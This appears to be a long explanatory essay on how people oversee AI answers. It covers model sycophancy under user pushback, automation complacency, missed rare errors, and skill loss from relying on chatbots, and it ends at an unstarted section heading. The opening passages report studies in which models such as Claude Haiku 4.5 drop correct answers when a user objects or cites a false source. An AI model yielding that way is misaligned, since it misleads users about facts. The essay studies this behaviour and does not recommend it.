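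Some models usually recheck their answer when a user objects, if the problem is one they can work out for themselves. Huang and Zhang gave six models a puzzle that involves updating two counters over many rounds, then either disputed the answer or stated the opposite opinion. Under most of the polite wordings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 redid the calculation in 70 to 91 percent of its replies, up from 15 percent when nobody objected, and most of those replies ended on the right answer. In the two wordings Huang and Zhang examined most closely, it was 51 to 65 percentage points more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. When a user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without visible work, and it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

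Huang and Zhang also inserted written derivations into Sonnet's earlier answer, some correct and some with one wrong step. The flawed derivations made Sonnet somewhat less likely to correct wrong answers. After one kind of bare challenge, Sonnet still corrected 57 percent of the wrong derivations and abandoned 6 percent of the right ones. After another kind, it corrected 38 percent and abandoned 4 percent. In both cases *c* is about a tenth of *r*, well below the 31 percent in the illustration. But these results come from 21 versions of a single arithmetic task, and in a fresh set it was unclear whether a correct derivation still made Sonnet less likely to abandon the right answer.

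On questions of fact, models are more likely to accept a claim that looks well supported. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) took multiple-choice questions that four frontier models had answered correctly and added a claim that a wrong option was right. The models adopted the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it was presented only as the user's belief, and the rate rose with the source's stated accuracy. When the user and such a source backed different wrong answers, models that switched usually sided with the source.

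Shapira and colleagues also told the models that a private grader, not the user, would see their answers. This made little difference, which counts against the idea that models agree mainly to please the user. The result suggests that sycophancy has more than one cause, though it doesn't refute Tang and colleagues, whose simulated users argued for much longer and often appealed to emotion. In a single exchange, models may treat a user's word as stronger evidence than it is.

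Users can easily fake the support they give for an objection, or get it wrong. Most of the models moved nearly as far when a user reported a lookup tool's result as when the tool returned it directly. In a test of older models such as ChatGPT-4o, *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) found that rebuttals with citations had the highest rate of making models switch to a wrong answer, while simple rebuttals produced the most corrections. A user who cites a textbook but misremembers it may therefore be more likely to mislead a model than one who only says the answer is wrong.

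Making models firmer doesn't solve this by itself. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted suggestions from the user and from a trustworthy source when half the suggestions were right. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 percent of the user's suggestions and 27 percent of the source's, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 and 98 percent. Opus was harder to mislead than Sonnet, but also harder to correct. Telling a model not to be sycophantic had a similar effect, lowering both rates.

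Training can have the same side effect. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to keep right answers when users objected without evidence. This often made the models worse at using evidence when they were given it. In the most extreme case, a Llama model gave in 33 percentage points less often but corrected its errors about 50 points less often when shown evidence. Training on both skills at once helped, though not on every dataset. Even before this training, the models made less use of a correct reference note when the user presented it as a personal opinion, so users who know the answer but don't cite a source may have more trouble correcting a model.

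Being able to check an answer independently may help a model more than being generally firmer. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reaches this conclusion from tests with scripted groups of peers, in which models resisted the group best on questions they could check for themselves. The shop owner's chatbot can add 20 percent to 96, get 115.20, and find its mistake, however vague or rude the objection was. If the owner says that one item was exempt from sales tax, the chatbot may have nothing to check that against, so the correction depends on the owner being right.

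## Why people stop checking even when they could

The shop owner can mention that an item is exempt only after checking the table closely enough to see that its price is wrong. People often skip this check even when they know enough to spot the error. They can get into the habit of skipping it within minutes, which is too soon for them to have forgotten how sales tax works.

Psychologists studied this habit in flight simulations decades before chatbots. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked volunteers to steer an aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the volunteers were supposed to catch. Its reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, volunteers with the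 constant system were much worse than the others at catching its failures. In a second experiment, volunteers only had to watch the engine, and they caught the failures well with either system. The faults were therefore easy enough to see, and volunteers in the first experiment probably missed them because they were attending to their other tasks.

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later reviewed research of this kind in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. Automation bias also affects both groups, and neither training nor instructions prevented it in the studies they reviewed. The reminders to check important answers under many chat windows may not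 prevent it either.

Chatbot users are usually busy with something else. A business owner using a chatbot for a tax return wants the return finished, and checking the chatbot's work takes time away from customers, suppliers and the rest of the return. Its mistakes are also harder to notice than an engine fault, which shows on a gauge, because a wrong column of prices looks just like a right one.

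### A good record and rare errors

How carefully users should check an answer depends partly on how likely they think it is to be wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) draws on models in which people weigh how likely the system is to be right, how likely they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. A run of good answers raises their estimate of how likely the system is to be right. A user who carefully checks ten answers should find about two errors if one answer in five is wrong, but will find none about 90 percent of the time if one in a hundred is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people may accept an output unchecked when a task demands more time or mental capacity than they can spare.

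Even people who do check are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. The best evidence comes from visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred contained a tool, they missed 30 percent.

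Later experiments suggest that people who rarely find a target give up sooner and want more evidence before they report one. In signal detection terms, their response bias changes more than their sensitivity. Some misses are also slips of habit, in which a person has pressed "nothing there" so many times that they press it again before they finish looking. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that letting people take back their last response removed most of the extra misses that occur when targets are rare. They used a fairly simple search, and other researchers found that the extra misses persisted in harder ones.

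Reading a chatbot's answer is a different task from searching a picture, so these percentages won't carry over exactly. But a reader could easily show both main changes, skimming after fifty good answers and then explaining away a figure that looks a little odd.

Better AI can make users less vigilant and still leave them with fewer uncaught errors, because there are fewer errors to miss. In 1,000 of Wolfe's pictures, people would miss about 35 tools if half the pictures contained one (7 percent of 500), but about three if one in a hundred did (30 percent of 10). If an AI system makes half as many errors, the share that users miss has to more than double before more errors get through. Reduced vigilance is more dangerous when a few of the remaining errors are very harmful, or when a user applies habits formed on easy questions to hard ones.

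### What people do with wrong advice

Experiments show that people readily accept wrong answers from chatbots. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials in total. Participants answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind easily. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

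Participants answered seven such questions. Those with access to AI could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer about half the time and the tempting wrong answer the rest of the time, always with a short explanation. Participants then typed whatever answer they chose.

Across the three experiments, participants who consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer adopted it 73.2 percent of the time. They rejected it and answered correctly 19.7 percent of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly 7.1 percent of the time. Shaw and Nave call adopting the wrong answer "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

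The 73.2 percent overstates how often a lack of scrutiny was the problem. In the first experiment, participants without a chatbot got only 45.8 percent of the questions right, so many of those who accepted the tempting answer would probably have given it anyway. Others may have thought hard about the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is more informative. On questions where the chatbot was set to be wrong, participants with access to it got 31.5 percent right, including those who didn't consult it. That is 14.3 percentage points below the group without a chatbot, so access to faulty advice reduced the number of correct answers by about 30 percent.

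The next table shows how often participants who consulted the chatbot rejected its advice. These rates are similar to a false-objection rate and a hit rate, except that participants could reject the advice by typing a different answer, without telling the chatbot it was wrong.

| Experiment and group | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 7.3% | 20.2% |
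| Second, no time limit | 19.7% | 25.4% |
| Second, 30 seconds per question | 32.6% | 27.7% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 12.4% | 20.0% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 7.8% | 42.3% |

In the third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after every question whether they had got it right. They rejected wrong advice twice as often as the comparison group and rejected right advice less often. If they had simply become more suspicious of the chatbot, they would have rejected both more often. They became more selective within a few questions, which suggests that many people in the comparison group could have caught more errors with more effort. Participants received the money and the feedback together, so the two effects can't be separated, and the feedback also showed them that the chatbot was often wrong. Even with the money and feedback,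 they accepted wrong advice 57.9 percent of the time.

A limit of 30 seconds had a less clear effect. Participants under time pressure were about as likely to follow wrong advice as those with no limit, but they also rejected more of the right advice. Some of these rejections may be missed deadlines, which Shaw and Nave counted as wrong answers. The difference in how well participants distinguished right advice from wrong was too uncertain to count as an effect. Time pressure did make it harder to replace wrong advice with a good answer, which participants did in only 6.2 percent of the cases where the advice was wrong.

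Participants who scored higher on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, were also less likely to accept wrong advice in the pooled data, although the second experiment alone showed no such link. Participants one standard deviation above average in trust in AI had about four times the odds of accepting a wrong answer rather than rejecting it and finding the right one. These are correlations, and people may trust a chatbot more because they find such questions difficult. The results therefore don't separate inattention from lack of skill, although the effect of payment and feedback is hard to explain unless some capable people weren't paying attention.

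### Fewer people admit that they don't know

Users can also stop noticing that they have no basis for judging an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested this in five experiments with 3,132 participants (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 2026). Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got nearly all the questions wrong.

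In one experiment, participants declined to answer 44 percent of questions when they had no AI and 3 percent when they could ask one for advice. The advice in that experiment consisted of wrong answers prepared in advance to avoid technical failures. When advice appeared unprompted, the share of declined questions fell from 35 to 1 percent.

People with AI advice also got fewer answers right. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports that accuracy fell from 27 to 9 percent. In two of the experiments, which had no money at stake, it fell from 28 to 10 percent and from 28 to 11 percent. People therefore lost more than 60 percent of the answers they would have got right unaided, about twice the proportion in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. The chatbot was wrong more often in the film experiments, and people probably give up a faint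 memory of a uniform more easily than a sum they have worked out. Some of the lost answers were no doubt lucky guesses.

In several experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for declining to answer. In the first experiment with these payments, people with AI still declined only 2 percent of the questions. The next experiment reminded participants of the payments before every question, and people with AI declined 8 percent, compared with 2 percent when no money was involved. Those who were paid also asked for advice less often (4.5 times out of six, compared with 5.3) and got more answers right (16 percent, compared with 11). People without AI declined 41 percent when money was at stake, so the payments closed only a small part of the gap between people with and without AI.

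Under these payments, a person should answer whenever they think they are more likely right than wrong. Participants with AI rated their confidence at about 74 out of 100, compared with 38 for those without it. Given their confidence, it made sense for participants with AI to answer. Their mistake was to believe a fluent answer about something few people had described in writing.

This matters for pushback because users often feel doubt before they have a specific objection. A user who thinks "I don't actually know this" has a reason to look it up, and may then find the error. But the film experiments are weaker evidence about people who could check and don't, since most participants could check the advice only against their memory.

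### How these error rates compare with real use

The chatbot was wrong about half the time in Shaw and Nave's experiments and nearly always in Marcoccia and colleagues'. Both teams made it wrong on purpose, because following good advice is usually sensible and only bad advice can test whether people can resist it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also found errors in most of the older models' factual answers, though they checked only a few. But current models are right far more often on ordinary questions. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, often answered the easier film questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest one.

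The results could overstate or understate how often real users reject a chatbot's wrong answers. The error rates in these experiments were high, and if people miss rare errors more often than common ones, users of a good chatbot may reject an even smaller share of its wrong answers than these participants did. But real users often know more about their own work than volunteers know about film costumes, and have more than 10 cents at stake, so they may reject more. The experiments also can't show how a good record builds trust, because the chatbot got about half of seven questions wrong. Participants presumably trusted it because they had used better chatbots before.

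*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gives a better idea of what users of current models face. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the top five models got 96 to 98 percent right. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8 percent, and the best scored 92.4 percent.

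Random mistakes would produce most of that drop. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors fall at random, it would get four questions in a row right about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴). The top five models also got at least one question right in every group. So a user who has seen one of them succeed can't be sure that it will handle the next version of the same question, and has no obvious warning about which version it will get wrong.

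Complacency does the most harm when a user sees a long run of successes on similar tasks and then an error that looks like the correct answers before it. Longer jobs make the problem worse. If each step is right 97 percent of the time and the errors are independent, a 20-step job has no errors only 54 percent of the time.

Kelly and colleagues chose their questions partly because a failure on them would surprise people, so the figures don't describe the average chat. Visual perception was involved in 73 percent of the wrong answers. An owner who photographs receipts and asks for a total therefore has more reason to worry about such errors than one who pastes in typed numbers.

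### When it makes sense not to check

A user who checks every answer from a reliable system wastes time. In the opinion essay *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, Stein warns of "learned carelessness" but grants that checking an answer can take longer than generating it, and that checking less is often efficient. Shaw and Nave also say that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice.

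Their own data support this. In the first experiment, participants with the chatbot answered 71.0 percent of questions correctly when its advice was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. Half the advice was wrong, so they averaged about 51 percent, compared with 45.8 percent for participants working alone. If people's behaviour stayed the same, access to the chatbot would improve accuracy as long as its advice was wrong less than nearly two-thirds of the time. These questions were unusually hard for people, so the chatbot would have to be wrong less often to help in areas where users do well on their own.

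A simple cost comparison shows when a check is worthwhile. Let *e* again be the chance that an answer is wrong, *q* the chance that a check would catch the error, *L* the loss if the error gets through, and *k* the cost of checking. A check pays for itself if

*e·q·L* > *k*

Suppose a check takes $2 of the owner's time and catches 80 percent of errors, and an uncaught error costs the owner $60 to sort out. Checking is then worthwhile if more than one answer in 24 is wrong. If one in five is wrong, each check saves $9.60 on average, well above its $2 cost, but if one in 50 is wrong, it saves only 96 cents and the owner does better to skip it.

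Under the rule, an owner might skip the check on a shop sign but should still check a tax return, where *L* is much larger. People who accept most answers unchecked are therefore not necessarily complacent. The evidence for complacency is stronger when they skip checks that would have taken little effort relative to the likely loss, or when they misjudge how often the system is wrong.

Users can easily underestimate the error rate, because they remember only the errors they noticed. Suppose the chatbot is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the owner checks a third of its answers. In 100 answers the owner will notice two or three errors, and might conclude that the chatbot is wrong less than 3 percent of the time. That is below the 4.2 percent threshold, so the owner stops checking, even though each check is worth $4.80. After that the owner notices hardly any errors, and the chatbot seems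 even more reliable. An owner who calculated the error rate from only the checked answers would have estimated 8 percent and kept checking.

The owner's decision can also make sense for the owner while hurting other people. Suppose an uncaught error costs customers $40, and an owner who catches an error reports it 80 percent of the time. Suppose each report is worth $50 to other users because it helps the company fix the problem. Catching an error is then worth an average of $80 to other people, on top of the $60 it saves the owner. The table shows the average value of one check, which still costs $2.

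| Share of answers that are wrong | Value of a check to the owner | Value of a check to everyone, owner included |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $9.60 | $22.40 |
| 5% | $2.40 | $5.60 |
| 2% | $0.96 | $2.24 |
| 1% | $0.48 | $1.12 |

When 2 percent of answers are wrong, the owner loses more than they gain by checking an answer, but the check is still worth making once other people's losses are counted. On these invented figures, the same conflict exists at any error rate between 1.8 and 4.2 percent. An AI system that improved from 5 percent errors to 2 percent would move into this range, and careful, well-informed users would stop checking while it was still worthwhile overall.

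The value of reporting an error is the least certain number here. It may be close to zero for a common error but could be much higher for one that few users encounter, such as a mistake about an unusual tax exemption, because the next person to encounter it may not check either.

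## Whether relying on AI wears away the skill needed to check it

An owner who stops checking the chatbot's sums also stops practising them. After a few years, the owner might look closely at a wrong column of prices and miss the error. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants. Once a plant runs automatically, its operators watch the controls and take over only when something goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that they need more skill than the average operator because the situations they have to handle are unusually hard, but automation gives them less practice.

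The same applies to knowledge. People recall it more easily if they use it often, and operators learn how a plant works by acting on it and seeing what happens. The first operators of automated plants had run them by hand for years. Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. Similarly, the shop's owner used to keep the books by hand, but the apprentice never did.

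Operators who only monitor the plant need this knowledge too, because they must know how it should behave to notice when something is wrong. Bainbridge thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least experience of failure.

### What fades without practice

In a 1998 meta-analysis, Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled results from 53 articles on how well people keep a trained skill they don't use. After more than a year without practice, performance was about 1.4 standard deviations lower than just after training, so the average person would do worse than about nine in ten people who had just finished the course. Performance declined more on mental tasks and tasks judged on accuracy than on physical tasks and tasks judged on speed. Checking an AI's answer is a mental task that depends on accuracy, so it is the kind of skill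 that declines more without practice.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on these mental tasks. Paying attention while the automation is on may therefore preserve some skill, but a study of 16 pilots at one point in time can't establish that.

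Office skills can fade too. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a 2018 study of accountants who had spent more than a decade using an automated accounting system that did not use AI. When they lost access to it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Chatbots have not been widely used for long enough to study their effects over a similar period.

### Experiments that take the AI away

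The strongest evidence on AI comes from experiments that randomly give some people an AI assistant, remove it, and then test everyone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first two, participants solved 11 or 12 problems with fractions, such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some had a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The third experiment used reading comprehension. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

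The table shows how people did on the last three problems. The final column is calculated from the other figures and excludes skipped problems.

| Experiment and group | Solved | Skipped | Solved, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, fractions, after using AI | 57% | 20% | 71% |
| First, fractions, no AI | 74% | 11% | 83% |
| Second, fractions, after using AI | 71% | 10% | 79% |
| Second, fractions, no AI | 77% | 7% | 83% |
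| Third, reading, after using AI | 76% | 8% | 83% |
| Third, reading, no AI | 89% | 1% | 90% |

People who had used AI skipped more problems and solved a smaller share of those they attempted. The first experiment probably exaggerates the difference. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and people with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. This removed 26 percent of the group without AI but only 3 percent of the group with it, so the AI group kept more people who were bad at fractions. The second experiment instead used a test taken before the AI was available, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

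The difference is more likely to come from practice than from forgetting, since people don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes. Participants without AI worked through every problem and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. They tested people immediately, so their results don't show whether the effect would disappear by the next day or build up over months of use.

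In the second experiment, 61 percent of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They later solved 65 percent of the problems, compared with 76 percent for those who had asked for hints or clarification. People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so these results don't show that hints are harmless. Those who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89 percent, compared with 77 percent for people who never had it. Ignoring an assistant shouldn't make anyone better at fractions, so these people were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, even though the three easy problems at the start showed no clear difference between the groups.

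*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, a 2026 experiment with logic puzzles, reports that people asked for help more often when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once the help was gone. People who find puzzles hard are also more likely to ask, so the help itself may not have caused the worse performance.

### Learning something for the first time

Skills that people never acquire are easier to see in school mathematics. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took an exam without notes or computers. The researchers assigned whole classes to practise with their books alone, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a tutoring version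 of it. The tutor had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and was told to give hints but not the answer.

Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than the books-only group in practice but 17 percent lower on the exam. The books-only group averaged about 32 out of 100 on the exam, and the chatbot group about five marks fewer. Students with the tutor scored 127 percent higher than the books-only group in practice and about the same on the exam, so the tutor avoided nearly all the harm but did not help students learn more than they would have with a textbook.

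The students who used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, which supports Macnamara and colleagues' warning that such losses can go unnoticed. But the students took the exam right after practising, so the results are weak evidence of what they remembered later. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had done coursework with AI showed lasting losses.

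Working adults can miss out on learning as well. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python package for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, and half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could produce the complete code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The AI group finished the programs about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

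Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Twelve people relied on it to write or fix their code and averaged below 40 percent. Another seven asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors, and they averaged 65 percent, nearly the same as the group without AI. The four people who repeatedly asked the assistant to find or fix their errors had the lowest average, 24 percent. They may have learned little because the AI did the debugging, or they may have asked for so much help because they were already struggling.

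In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, a problem that could affect any online experiment of this kind. A stricter warning only reduced the share to about 25 percent. They then moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to confirm that people were complying.

### Ten years of maths homework

Experiments that last an hour can't show what happens to students who have had a chatbot for years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a 2026 review of the evidence, reports that records of AI use cover millions of interactions but contain no learning outcomes, while experiments measure learning in about a thousand people at most.

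One of the few exceptions is *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), which compared two kinds of problem on ALEKS, an online maths platform with more than four million students a year. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer, but problems that involve reading and adjusting a graph on the screen are much harder to give to a chatbot. If students were using AI, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to the time they spent on graph problems after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

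Over the next eleven quarters, the relative time fell by 27 percent for college students, 31 percent in high school and 9 percent in middle school, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. On a related college placement test, students also sped up on word problems when unsupervised. They did not speed up under supervision, so they had probably not just become quicker at word problems.

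Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at supervised test questions that the software had assigned at random. The odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. If students would otherwise have got 60 percent of the word problems right, they would now get about 53 percent. In unsupervised tests, the same relative odds rose by 85 percent. A change in the curriculum or the students might explain one of these results, but it is hard to see how it could explain both.

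The estimate of lost knowledge is imprecise. It comes from 6,698 answers, and the 95 percent interval runs from a 2 percent to a 44 percent fall in the odds. The researchers also couldn't see which students had used AI. But the study is better evidence of a lasting effect than the short experiments, because it covers several years and uses tests separate from the students' homework.

Some learners seem to use AI without falling behind. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, between 2018 and 2025, and infers AI use from patterns in their practice records. People whose practice looked more AI-assisted improved more slowly, unless they were linked to the teams of two elite contests. Among recent entrants who reached one of these contests, a bigger shift towards AI-style practice was even associated with better results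 when AI was not available. The paper's explanation is that contests without AI select people who use it to supplement their practice and screen out those who use it as a replacement. If so, the elite group's results don't show how AI would affect an average programmer.

### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known evidence that experts' skills decay comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor works. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They looked only at procedures done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. In the later period, doctors had the software on only some days.

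*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that nineteen doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies before the change and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards. The 95 percent interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All the doctors had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

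But the study did not randomly assign procedures to the period before or after. According to the review, the patients may have differed, or detection may vary with the season or may already have been falling. The evidence is also limited to one country and three months on either side. Lenharo quotes a co-author, Yuichi Mori, as saying that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

Mori also co-authored a Norwegian trial that found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was withdrawn. The researchers counted the procedures in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

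| Group | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths with AI. After the AI was removed, neither group differed clearly from its starting point once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any effect might therefore fade once people go back to working alone, which would fit a change in habits better than a loss of knowledge. A doctor used to waiting for the software to draw a box on the screen may search less actively, and an earlier study found that doctors' eyes moved less when they used such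 software.

The two results also differ less than they appear to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the adjusted interval is compatible with a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, or with a rise to about 31. They also gained nothing measurable from the AI, which suggests that they may not have relied on it enough to lose much skill.

The evidence on office workers is mostly self-reported. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people for Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University and collected 936 examples of AI use at work. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in themselves reported more. Respondents also said they spent less effort producing material and more effort verifying it and adapting it to their needs.

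This survey didn't test anyone's ability, though it is often taken as evidence that AI weakens critical thinking. It also can't show whether trusting AI led people to think less, since they may trust it more on easy tasks that need little thought. Lee and colleagues do identify one obstacle related to skill, which is that people found it difficult to improve the AI's responses in fields they didn't know well.

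### AI that teaches, and skills people can do without

Several studies have found that people learn from AI or at least lose nothing by using it. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people in which scores rose by 17 percent after maths help written by ChatGPT and by about 2 percent with no help. The difference between the gains from ChatGPT's help and from human tutors' help was small enough to be due to chance. The help consisted of worked solutions, which a learner can study before trying the next problem.

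Even an assistant that writes the whole answer doesn't always weaken the user's skills. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners learned to program with or without a code generator. When the generator was taken away, those who had used it did about as well as the others. A week later they did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. They had also spent part of their training modifying code by hand, which may have given them practice they would not have got from copying.

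Comparisons between AI systems suggest that design matters. Learners using *AI Cosmos* (2026), a system built for teaching, gained about half a standard deviation more than learners with a plain assistant. The interval is wide (0.10 to 1.05), and the comparison doesn't show whether either system beats a good textbook. In medicine, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI detection later did better colonoscopies than those who trained without it. The study used existing records from only six doctors, so a couple of talented trainees could account for the result.

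People may also lose a skill they no longer need. Few shop owners, for example, need to do long division on paper. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because mistakes in syntax, the spelling and punctuation of code, are easy to correct with AI or a web search. They considered it more important for programmers to read code, find errors in it and understand its design.

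It can be hard to tell in advance which skills are dispensable. Liu and colleagues point out that a calculator can handle fractions, but students need to understand them before they can learn algebra. The owner can forget how to divide 120 by 1.2 by hand and still check the chatbot well, as long as they remember that the tax is a fifth of the price before tax. Keeping a skill also matters more when a failure would be disastrous. Bastani and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator, which advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot so they could still fly safely if it failed.

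### Doing the task and spotting the mistake

Nearly all of these studies test whether people can do a task without AI. Oversight requires them to notice when the AI has done it wrong, and people can have one ability without the other. A business owner who can't write a pricing program may still notice that its prices are absurd. Someone who can do the sum may still accept a wrong answer because it looks plausible, as many of Shaw and Nave's participants probably did.

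A simple model shows how losing the ability to solve problems could affect the ability to check an AI's answers. Suppose a user checks each answer by solving the problem again, objects if the results differ, and doesn't object if they skip the problem. If the user never makes the same mistake as the AI, the hit rate is the share of problems the user doesn't skip, and the false-objection rate is the share the user tries but gets wrong. The next table applies this model to Liu and colleagues' two fraction experiments, assuming that one AI answer in five is wrong.

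| Experiment and group | Hit rate | False-objection rate | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, no AI | 89% | 15% | 60% |
| First, after using AI | 80% | 23% | 47% |
| Second, no AI | 93% | 16% | 59% |
| Second, after using AI | 90% | 19% | 54% |

On these assumptions, users who had relied on AI would still object to most errors, but more of their objections would be mistaken. The hit rates are far too high for ordinary use, because few people rework every problem the AI has solved. If users tend to make the same mistakes as the AI, as an apprentice taught by the chatbot might, the loss of skill would lower the hit rate more than it does here.

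A few studies come closer to measuring error detection. In Shen and Tamkin's quiz, the AI group fell furthest behind on debugging questions, which ask people to find and diagnose faults in code. The programmers without AI had met more errors during the task and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them to recognize such errors. But Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned to compare types of question, and with 26 people in each group the ranking could be partly due to chance. Debugging questions also alert people to look for a fault, a warning chatbot users usually don't get.

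In the Turkish experiment, students missed real AI errors. When asked simply for the answer, the ordinary chatbot was right only about half the time, and its mistakes lowered the students' practice marks. Arithmetic errors lowered marks about as much as reasoning errors did, although high school students should find arithmetic errors easier to catch. Bastani and colleagues take this as a sign that students were copying. The experiment shows that students checked poorly while using the AI, but not whether earlier reliance had made them worse at checking.

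To find that out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to work with or without AI for several months, then give both groups the same AI answers, some of them wrong, and record which answers each group objected to. They would also need to repeat the test after a period without AI, because the colonoscopy results suggest that some of the loss may be temporary.

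## Whether experts and experienced users catch more AI errors

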